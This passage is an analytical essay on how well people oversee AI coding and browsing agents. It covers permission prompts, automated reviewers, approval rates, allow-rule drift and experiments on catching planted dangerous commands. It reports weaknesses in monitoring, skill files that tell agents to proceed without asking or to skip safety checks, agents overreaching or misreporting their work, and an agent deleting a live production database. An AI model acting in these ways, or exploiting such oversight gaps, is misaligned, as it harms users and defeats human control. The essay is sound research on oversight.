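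The leak lasted two hours and 22 minutes, until the operators closed a second valve on the same pipe, apparently at the suggestion of a supervisor who had just come on shift. About half of the reactor core melted. The accident fits the prediction that people often act wrongly at first. The operators responded promptly, but they acted on a mistaken understanding of the plant's condition and held it for more than two hours.

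An agent's report that a step has succeeded can be like the light on that panel. The agent usually learns the result from whatever its tool returns, which may show only that another program accepted the command. Here are some examples from the shop's database clean-up:

| What the agent reports | What the report may rest on | An independent check |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted 212 test accounts | The database ran the command and returned a number | Compare the list of customers with recent orders before and after |
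| It sent the invoices | The mail server accepted the messages | Look for returned messages and confirm that a customer received one |
| It backed up the old table | The backup program ended without an error | Restore the copy on a spare machine and read some records |
| It fixed the invoice program | The tests passed, including tests the agent wrote | Run last month's invoices again and compare the totals |

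Asking the agent whether it is sure is not an independent check if it answers from the same returned text. A second model that reads only the agent's log has the same problem. The shop needs evidence directly from the database, the mail system or the restored backup, which an ordinary program can often collect.

People may still ignore independent evidence. The operators at Three Mile Island had a high temperature reading from the pipe beyond the relief valve, but they discounted it because an earlier leak had kept it high for some time. If a shop's invoice check fails every night for a harmless reason, its staff will probably ignore the failure on the night the agent deletes the wrong table. The shop has to fix the nightly failure before it can rely on the check.

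The Air France stall warning had a related weakness, because it was silent both when the aircraft was safe and when the computers had no valid readings. A monitoring page that shows a green light when it receives no data has the same fault, and should instead show that the data is missing.

### What takeover times measure

Driving experiments can provide repeated measurements, which accidents can't. In a typical study, a driver sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. The car then signals the driver to take over, or a hazard appears, and the experimenters record how long the driver takes to steer or brake.

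In 2019 Bo Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in a meta-analysis. The average takeover took a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, such as reading a screen. They responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, or if the request included a sound or vibration and not only a visual signal. Conditions with longer average times also had more variation between drivers, so a designer who plans for the average will leave the slowest drivers short of time.

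Drivers also took over faster when the situation was more urgent. This makes the average takeover time hard to interpret, because it reflects both how quickly drivers can respond and how quickly they think they need to. A driver with ten seconds to spare may take six because there is no reason to hurry.

A fast takeover can also be a bad one. The Air France pilot took the controls almost immediately, but he didn't understand the aircraft's speed, altitude limits or control law. Similarly, when an agent's user answers an urgent prompt in three seconds, the response time doesn't show whether they understood the request.

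Newer research on partial automation looks at what drivers do before they have to take over. These systems steer and control the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not differ significantly from that in manual driving.

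The studies behind these results disagree. Vasta and Biondi describe some that found partial automation lowered workload, others that found no change, and one that found supervising the system for a long time raised it. Gaspar and Carney found slightly longer glances at the car's touchscreen but no increase in the total time drivers spent looking away. Goncalves and colleagues found no difference in how closely drivers' gaze stayed on the road ahead.

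Part of the disagreement over workload may come from how researchers measure it. They infer it from questionnaires, heart rate, brain activity and reaction times, which often produce different results for the same driver. Increases in some studies may also have cancelled out decreases in others, so the lack of a significant difference in the pooled results is weak evidence that workload stays the same. The finding on attention is more useful for predicting takeovers, because Zhang and colleagues found that visual tasks slow takeovers.

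An older review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a much larger effect on workload, perhaps partly because it included cars that needed less supervision. It compared manual driving with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front while the driver steers, and with "highly automated driving", which also takes over the steering.

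| | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload as drivers rated it, out of 100 | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car, relative to manual | 100% | 112% | 261% |

The jump came when drivers no longer had to steer. Drivers who steer have to look at the road every few seconds, which keeps their attention there even if they would rather read. An agent that asks about every edit also brings its user back often, but the user can answer a prompt without looking at the work.

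De Winter and colleagues found that drivers could be more aware of their surroundings with automation if they had instructions or a reason to look for objects, but that awareness fell when they did unrelated tasks. This suggests that a company should give an agent's supervisor something specific to look for, such as deletions outside the test accounts, and not just ask them to watch the agent.

### When an agent can wait

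An aircraft keeps flying while its pilot works out what has happened, and the Air France crew had less than a minute before the stall. Even after a reactor shuts down, radioactive material in the core keeps producing heat, at first around 6% of the heat at full power, which is why the loss of cooling water at Three Mile Island was so dangerous.

An agent waiting at a permission prompt is in a much safer position than Flight 447 was, because its user can spend half an hour reading the log, questioning a colleague or checking the database, while the captain had no time for this. Designers of nuclear plants try not to rely on operators in the first minutes of an accident, but the designer of an agent can often give its user as much time as they need.

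Pausing therefore removes much of the time pressure behind the fifth prediction, but it doesn't give the user knowledge they lack. The extra time helps the shop only if the user can find better evidence and has a reason to look for it.

A pause also can't undo an action that has already taken effect outside the system. The agent may have sent an email, made a payment or deleted a file from a shared folder that syncs to other computers. Programs it started may keep running after the agent stops, so a stop button has to stop those programs too, and the user needs to know which ones they are.

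The rest of the business also keeps running while the agent waits. Suppose the agent has merged half of the shop's duplicate customer records and then stops to ask a question. Customers are still placing orders, some of which may go to records the agent was about to remove. The invoice program will run at midnight whether or not anyone has answered. A long pause could do more harm than finishing the merge or undoing it. Ideally, an agent should reach a state that is safe to leave before it asks, for example by preparing all the merges in a copy of the database.

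Supervising many agents brings back the time pressure, even when no crash is imminent, because agents sit idle while they wait for decisions. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, each of which works for 30 minutes before it needs a decision, and a careful decision takes three minutes. The person can make 20 decisions an hour, so each agent gets one decision an hour and spends about half its time waiting. To keep all the agents working, the person would have to cut each decision to about a minute and a half.

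Agents may also depend on one another. One agent might pause to ask its supervisor whether the customer list is wrong while another uses the same list to send refunds. If the supervisor stops only the first agent, the second will keep sending refunds, which is the more urgent problem. The supervisor would have to know which agents share the list, or be able to stop them all.

The hardest delay to remove is the time before anyone realises they need to step in. Takeover experiments usually measure response time from when the car sounds an alert or a hazard appears. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew at once that they had an emergency, but took more than two hours to find and close off the leak. An agent that deletes the wrong table and reports success may give its user no sign of trouble until the invoices fail at the end of the month, so the user may not know to press a pause button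 before then.

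## Experiments on people reviewing agents' work

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user answers. In 2026, several teams tested how people use that pause by planting bad requests or faulty work in an agent's output and counting how much of it people caught. Their results are relevant to the first two predictions, that people catch a smaller share of problems as an agent grows more reliable and as a session goes on. Some of the experiments also help distinguish people who did not look from people who looked at something that could not have revealed the problem.

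### One dangerous command per person

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated reviewer would replace most permission prompts in the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

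The testers denied the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked six that the reviewer allowed. Simple subtraction gives the rest:

| | People denied it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
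| Reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had run only when both the person and the reviewer allowed it, they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone would have stopped.

That is even less than their low catch rate would suggest. People denied about 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the reviewer's, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, not six. Some commands may have been hard for both to recognise. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two of them could account for the overlap.

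The calculation applies to people who answer every prompt. Someone who saw only the requests that a reviewer found doubtful might do much better, because they would get far fewer prompts and a larger share of them would be dangerous.

### What 13.6% leaves out

The testers can't be judged on their catch rate alone, because a reviewer who denied everything would catch every dangerous command. Their rate of denying safe commands matters too, and Anthropic does not report it for either side. That rate strongly affects d′, the measure of how well someone tells dangerous commands from safe ones. If the testers denied one safe command in ten, a 13.6% catch rate would give a d′ of about 0.2, which is close to guessing. If they denied one in a thousand, d′ would be about 2.0, and their main problem would be reluctance to deny anything.

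Some evidence suggests that the automated reviewer does not get its high score by blocking indiscriminately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. But these figures come from different commands than those in the comparison, so they can't supply its missing half.

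The testers also had little reason to care about the outcome, because they worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted folder would not affect them. A developer looking at their own company's database might read more carefully. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The testers' level of skill is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

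Anthropic sells the product and published the result to explain a change to it, so an independent replication would be useful. Willison, a software developer, finds it entirely believable that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems personally, and acknowledged in an earlier post that the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. That advice makes sense only if people who choose to review a few important changes do far better than these testers did, and the study did not test such people.

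The safest conclusion is that ordinary permission prompts caught very little under these conditions. Modest improvements in motivation would not close the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but we can't tell from the study how much of it came from prompts people didn't read and how much from prompts they read but didn't understand.

### What a fuller prompt adds

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) changed only the prompt in an experiment with 80 unpaid volunteers, which is one way to find out how much of the problem is missing evidence. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows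 that it breaks the user's rule.

Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions. The simplest interface gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details of the tool call. A third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The last, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them in one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. It did not indicate whether this broke the user's restrictions.

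The d′ column is calculated from the group totals.

| Interface | Forbidden requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | d′ | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s |

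d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average forbidden request and the average acceptable one, and it can be calculated from how often reviewers denied each kind. With the short description, volunteers denied 45% of the forbidden requests, so their cut-off was 0.126 standard deviations above the average forbidden request. They denied 8.3% of the acceptable ones, so the cut-off was 1.383 above the average acceptable request, and d′ is 1.383 − 0.126 = 1.26. With the ledger, the cut-off was 0.701 below the average forbidden request and 1.073 above the average acceptable one, so d′ is 1.073 + 0.701 = 1.77. Treating 20 people as one reviewer tends to understate how well each of them tells forbidden requests from acceptable ones, because some are more cautious than others.

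People who used the ledger were also more willing to deny requests. If they had used the same threshold for denying requests as people given the short description, they would have caught about 65% of the forbidden requests instead of 76%. So about 20 points of the 31-point improvement over the short description came from better distinguishing forbidden requests from acceptable ones. The other 11 came from greater caution, which also blocked some acceptable requests.

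Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The ledger's own contribution is uncertain. Compared with the full log, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 requests with each interface. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

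Half the requests in this experiment were forbidden, far more than an agent's user would normally see. Even an ideal reviewer catches a smaller share of dangerous requests when they are rarer. In the earlier example, one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop. Under those conditions, an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 1.26 would catch only about 11% of the dangerous requests. With the ledger's evidence, which raised d′ to 1.77, the reviewer would still catch only 34%.

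The 11% is close to the 13.6% of Anthropic's testers, but the two groups probably failed for different reasons. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, which implies that testers could have recognized the danger by reading and understanding the prompt. Volunteers who got the short description in Hossain and colleagues' study had no way to know what was in report.csv, even if they read every word.

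Short prompts can work well when they have room for the evidence. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a scripted day of 18 agent actions, such as handling email and arranging an airport trip. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who approved each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and let through 94.1% of the actions the task needed. Their d′ was about 1.8, as high as the ledger's, although they spent only about eight seconds on each prompt.

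These decisions were easier because the prompts described actions in everyday words, and anyone who knew the day's plan could see that it didn't include a $25 airport lounge pass. Some of the approvals may also have been reasonable. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Excluding that action, they blocked about 68%.

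### Checks that could not find the fault

Reviewing finished work gives people more freedom than a prompt does, since they can open the code and test it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded how 36 people used that freedom while each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, a mistake that the checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

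Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%, and one further task had no usable result. The rate varied widely by task. Nine of 12 people resolved a defect in which the agent's code for totaling members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. When the agent had to merge overlapping class times and its code also merged back-to-back classes, only one person in 12 resolved the defect. A catch rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the experimenters plant, and the same must be true of Anthropic's 13.6%.

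Because Dissanayake and colleagues traced what people did in each task, their counts show where the 43 unresolved cases went wrong:

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a real risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
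| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Only the six cases in the top row look like plain neglect. In 28 others, people checked something but never produced a result that could have exposed the fault. For example, a person could find the billing error by reading the code closely, or by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it, however carefully the person read the output.

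The 23 general checks are hard to classify because a person who asks the agent to check its own code may be saving effort or may not know what else to try. The results by skill suggest that lack of knowledge was at least part of the reason. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is some evidence against the idea that practice at supervising agents makes up for lost practice at the work itself, although the study relied on self-reported experience and did not follow anyone over time.

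Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this difference does not show that five more minutes would have led them to resolve the rest.

### Confidence is a poor guide

People who missed a silent defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 participants who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they succeeded. But people who gave higher ratings than others had not necessarily checked more, so a company couldn't use the ratings to compare reviewers.

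An interface can make misplaced confidence worse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 technology workers. In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing interface, which lists every step. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a youth price it could not find, and only three of those six participants noticed.

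The next study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written explanation linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The study used different tasks for each format, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly. For example, a sensible clean-up plan doesn't show that the shop's agent chose the right 212 accounts.

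Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface and compared it with the old one. People took 230 seconds on average to identify wrong answers with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though with so few participants the difference could be chance. Overall, 37 of 48 judgements were correct with the new interface (77.1%), compared with 35 of 48 with the old one (72.9%).

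The reported averages imply that this small gain came from two extra correct judgements about answers that were right, and that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. However, their average confidence in the 11 wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7.

The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record, so an error in the record could produce a false tick. Hossain and colleagues designed their ledger to draw on a separate log of tool calls and their effects. Its users' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better than that of people with the full log. The two experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the source of the evidence mattered, but they give companies reason to be wary of summaries that present the agent's claims as completed checks. Hossain and colleagues also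 call for tests of what happens when a ledger is wrong, since a confident false statement could mislead people more than a plain prompt.

### Do catch rates fall during a session?

Anthropic's study is the most direct test of the second prediction. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Missing evidence can't easily explain the testers' decline either, because the prompts contained as much information at the end as at the start.

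The comparison may still exaggerate the effect of answering prompts. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts before it appeared, the late group would include more people who were careless from the start.

The fall in catches could also have happened while people were still reading the requests. After 50 harmless requests, an ideal reviewer would expect fewer dangerous ones and raise the cut-off for denying a request. The drop from 17% to 5% corresponds to raising the cut-off by about 0.7 standard deviations. If dangerous and safe requests were easy to tell apart (a d′ of 3), an ideal reviewer would raise it that much after concluding that dangerous requests were eight times rarer than first thought. To distinguish this from fatigue, Anthropic would need to publish how often testers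 denied safe commands early and late.

Dissanayake and colleagues saw the opposite trend. Their participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. In between, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks afterwards, but they more often recognised a defect when their checks exposed it. Practice may have helped, and so may suspicion, since one participant took the results as a sign that the questions contained traps. The two results don't conflict, because six varied tasks with feedback are very different from 50 similar prompts without it.

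In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts over a short session did no better, as they should have if tiredness were the main problem. A second group of 44 people saw only ten of the 18 actions, because a model had already let eight necessary ones through. They blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly less than the people who saw all 18, and the difference could easily be chance. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

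A third group in that experiment wrote standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then saw about 11 prompts each and approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action and 46% in the group whose prompts a model had screened. Yan could not determine why. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. They reported about as much control as everyone else. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, but the overall result was similar without them.

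The second prediction therefore holds best for long runs of similar prompts, where people get little feedback on their mistakes. Field data on code review are consistent with it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience. None of this evidence yet shows whether people approve requests out of habit or because they reasonably believe the next one will be harmless.

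### Do catch rates fall as agents improve?

None of these experiments properly tested the first prediction, because none gave different groups the same requests while varying how many were bad. People caught 45% of forbidden requests with Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt, when half the requests were forbidden, and 60% in Yan's study, when seven of the 18 requests went too far. They caught under 14% in Anthropic's study, where each person encountered a single dangerous command. This rough pattern across studies broadly fits the theory, but the studies also differed in participants, tasks, stakes and wording.

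Yan's second group is a small piece of evidence against the prediction. Seven of the ten prompts this group saw were for unrequested actions, compared with seven of 18 in the group that saw everything, yet the second group caught no more of them. This may be because nobody told participants whether their answers were right. Earlier research on rare targets found that people adjust less to how common a target is without feedback. Participants may also have assumed that a model had already removed the worst requests.

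A result from Dissanayake and colleagues seems to fit the prediction on a small scale, with a single success by the agent apparently enough to make people relax. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but one of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

Only six people provided those 11 cases, however, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants resolved 39% of the defects that came before the visible failure in each round, so 50% is a modest improvement on that rate, while 9% is far below it. The difference between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but a few more participants could change it considerably.

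A better experiment would vary the share of dangerous requests, from perhaps one in five to one in 200, and keep the prompts and the stakes the same. It would record needless denials as well as dangerous requests caught, and give only some participants feedback. It would also include many more prompts than the study of the ledger, in which volunteers made 12 decisions at a median of 33 seconds each. Fifty such decisions would take almost half an hour, and nobody has measured whether people would still be reading the ledger by the end.

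## Usage data and incident reports from deployed agents

Participants in an experiment have to answer each prompt, but people who use an agent at work can also stop the prompts by writing an allow rule or changing the permission mode. Usage data can therefore help show how often a dangerous request reaches a person at all, which the experiments could not address.

Most of the figures below come from Anthropic's Claude Code, but other products work similarly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that ask for approval while an agent runs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner, who compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automated decisions they can barely inspect or control.

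### Approving commands and rejecting plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in an earlier post.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click by reflex. The rate alone isn't enough to establish this, since even the ideal reviewer with strong evidence in the earlier example approved 98.8% of requests. Not every denial catches a danger, because people also deny safe commands, for instance when they would rather solve the problem another way.

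The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is more surprising. Users tend to write allow rules for commands they keep approving, which removes safe requests from the prompts. A larger share of the remaining requests should then be doubtful, and the approval rate should fall. It may have risen because newer models propose fewer bad commands, users pay less attention, or Anthropic counted differently.

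Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't simply approve everything the agent proposes. But this rate measures something different from how often they reject individual commands. A user who rejects a plan often just wants a different approach, and people who ask for a plan have already chosen to review one. Once they have approved it, they have less reason to object to the commands that carry it out.

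### How tiers drift upward

A company can write that shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, need a person's approval. Whether they do depends on each user's settings. Anthropic's figures suggest that many users have given that approval in advance:

| Claude Code setting | Share |
|---|---|
| Active command-line users who have written an allow rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who have used bypassPermissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
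| Interactive sessions that start in bypassPermissions mode | 25% |

The second row mixes mild choices with extreme ones, since "don't ask again" may cover a single harmless command. The allow rules are more worrying. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python rule is nearly as broad as a rule allowing any shell command, though it looks narrower, because an agent can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere.

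The 5% and 43% could be shares of all active users, in which case almost everyone who writes an allow rule gives the agent nearly unrestricted permission. They could also be shares of only the users with an allow rule, in which case about a quarter of all active users give it that much permission.

Turning prompts off or setting broad allow rules reduces how many dangerous commands people can catch. Suppose that people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands that reach them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and that such commands are spread evenly across sessions. If prompts were off in a quarter of sessions, people would catch about 10% of all dangerous commands, and broad allow rules would lower that further.

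Tiers are likely to drift towards more automation because a user can loosen a rule with one click and never see an annoying prompt again. Tightening a rule takes effort, and the user may never find out that it prevented anything. Rules also stay in the settings file after the task they were created for is finished. If the shop's owner allows Python so that an agent can tidy a spreadsheet, the same rule applies when the agent later works on the customer database.

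Anthropic's data fit this account. As of June 2026, the share of users with these allow rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. New users have had little time to write rules, so an influx of them should have pulled the share down.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), however, describes engineers who mostly rely on the automated reviewer but go back to checking the agent's work themselves when the stakes are high. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto verifies each tool call when an agent works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may be more careful than most.

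Switching back to manual approval can also unexpectedly reduce oversight. Claude Code ignores very broad allow rules while the automated reviewer is on, because those rules would let commands skip review, but it applies them again as soon as the user changes mode. A user who switches to Manual mode for a delicate job, and has forgotten an old rule allowing Python, lets the agent run any Python program without a prompt or review.

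Companies also change the default permission tier. Anthropic made the automated reviewer the default in Claude Code, then announced the same change for most of its Claude apps in October. This raises the level of automation for users who had been reading every prompt, but adds a check for those who had switched prompts off.

Instructions that other people wrote can also weaken oversight. A skill is a reusable instruction file that an agent loads when a task matches its description. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, analysed 1.53 million English skills from public code repositories. They estimate that 5.8% contain an instruction that loosens oversight, such as proceeding without asking the user or skipping a safety check. About 70% of these instructions apply unconditionally. The true share of skills that loosen oversight is probably higher than 5.8%, because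 the software that labelled the files missed about four in ten loosening instructions. Instructions that tighten oversight are more common, appearing in 16.9% of skills. These figures come from the files themselves, so they don't show how often agents load or follow the instructions.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared harm in real Claude Code sessions with and without the automated reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales: how severe any harm was, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 for severity meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

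Harm of severity level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the paid testers, these users were doing their own work and had a stake in the outcome.

But the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, including 63 per mode that involved serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. This could happen if, for example, a blocked command were enough to flag a session. Anthropic doesn't report what triggers a flag or how many sessions each mode had in total.

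Users also choose their own mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review changes to production systems personally, manual sessions will include more work on live databases, where an agent can do more damage. This would make manual approval look worse than it is. Session length could have the opposite effect. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, so sessions with the automated reviewer may contain more actions and more chances for harm.

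It is also unclear what counts as a manually approved session. If the term covers sessions in Manual mode with broad allow rules, some of the harmful commands never produced a prompt, and the 6.3% partly reflects commands that nobody was asked to review. The figure may still be the right comparison for a company choosing a default, because it reflects how people use Manual mode, but it would be a poor measure of how well they judge the prompts they see.

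The data-sharing requirement may have excluded the most sensitive work, since people with confidential code have more reason to refuse. Using a model as the grader also adds error, because a session log may not show whether a database was live or a test copy. The grader also had to classify whether a user had "explicitly asked" for an action. If it counted clicking "approve" as asking, it would have excluded some harmful actions that users had approved, and the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

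The comparison is some evidence that replacing prompts with an automated reviewer doesn't make ordinary use much more dangerous, but it doesn't establish that the reviewer more than halves serious harm. Anthropic could have tested that by giving the new default to randomly chosen accounts first and comparing all their sessions with everyone else's.

False alarms alone could explain how many of Gusto's sessions include a block by the automated reviewer. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of real tool calls at Anthropic. At that rate, a session of 26 tool calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶).

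### Do experienced users still oversee the agent?

A more hopeful explanation for the drift is that people stop approving each action because they have found a better way to supervise. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used data from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still started in Manual mode. The study divides each session into turns, which start when the agent begins working and end when it finishes, when it asks a question or when the user interrupts it.

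| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic infers that users move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are defensible, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting.

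Interruptions would increase somewhat even if users became no more watchful, because users who have switched off approval prompts have to interrupt the agent to correct it, while those who approve each action can deny a prompt. But this seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the share of automatic sessions rose from 20% to 40% and the interruption rate within each kind of session stayed fixed, the overall rate would rise from 5% to 9% only if users interrupted 21% of turns in automatic sessions and 1% in the others. Such a large difference seems unlikely, which suggests that experienced users also have other reasons to interrupt more.

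Those reasons may not include closer attention to danger. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually engaged from the start.

Anthropic had a model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other interruptions came from users who had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Some of the corrections may have stopped a harmful action, but the main categories are about getting the work done. If oversight means steering the work, the data support the view that it changes form, but they offer little evidence that interruptions replace the safety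 check that a permission prompt was meant to provide.

Agents also stop themselves. In 500,000 completed turns, they most often stopped to offer the user a choice of approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Anthropic employees intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December. Over the same months, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The employees may have been responding sensibly to a better agent, or they may have become complacent. Testing the first prediction, that people catch a smaller share of faults as an agent grows more reliable, would require knowing how many faults there were, which intervention counts don't show.

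The study also covers nearly a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

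Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be watching it. Zhou told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. He said one agent worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. During those seven hours, Zhou relied on the automated reviewer and his company's deny rules for protection.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account from just over 30 hours later. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives a later account from Railway, the company that hosted the database.

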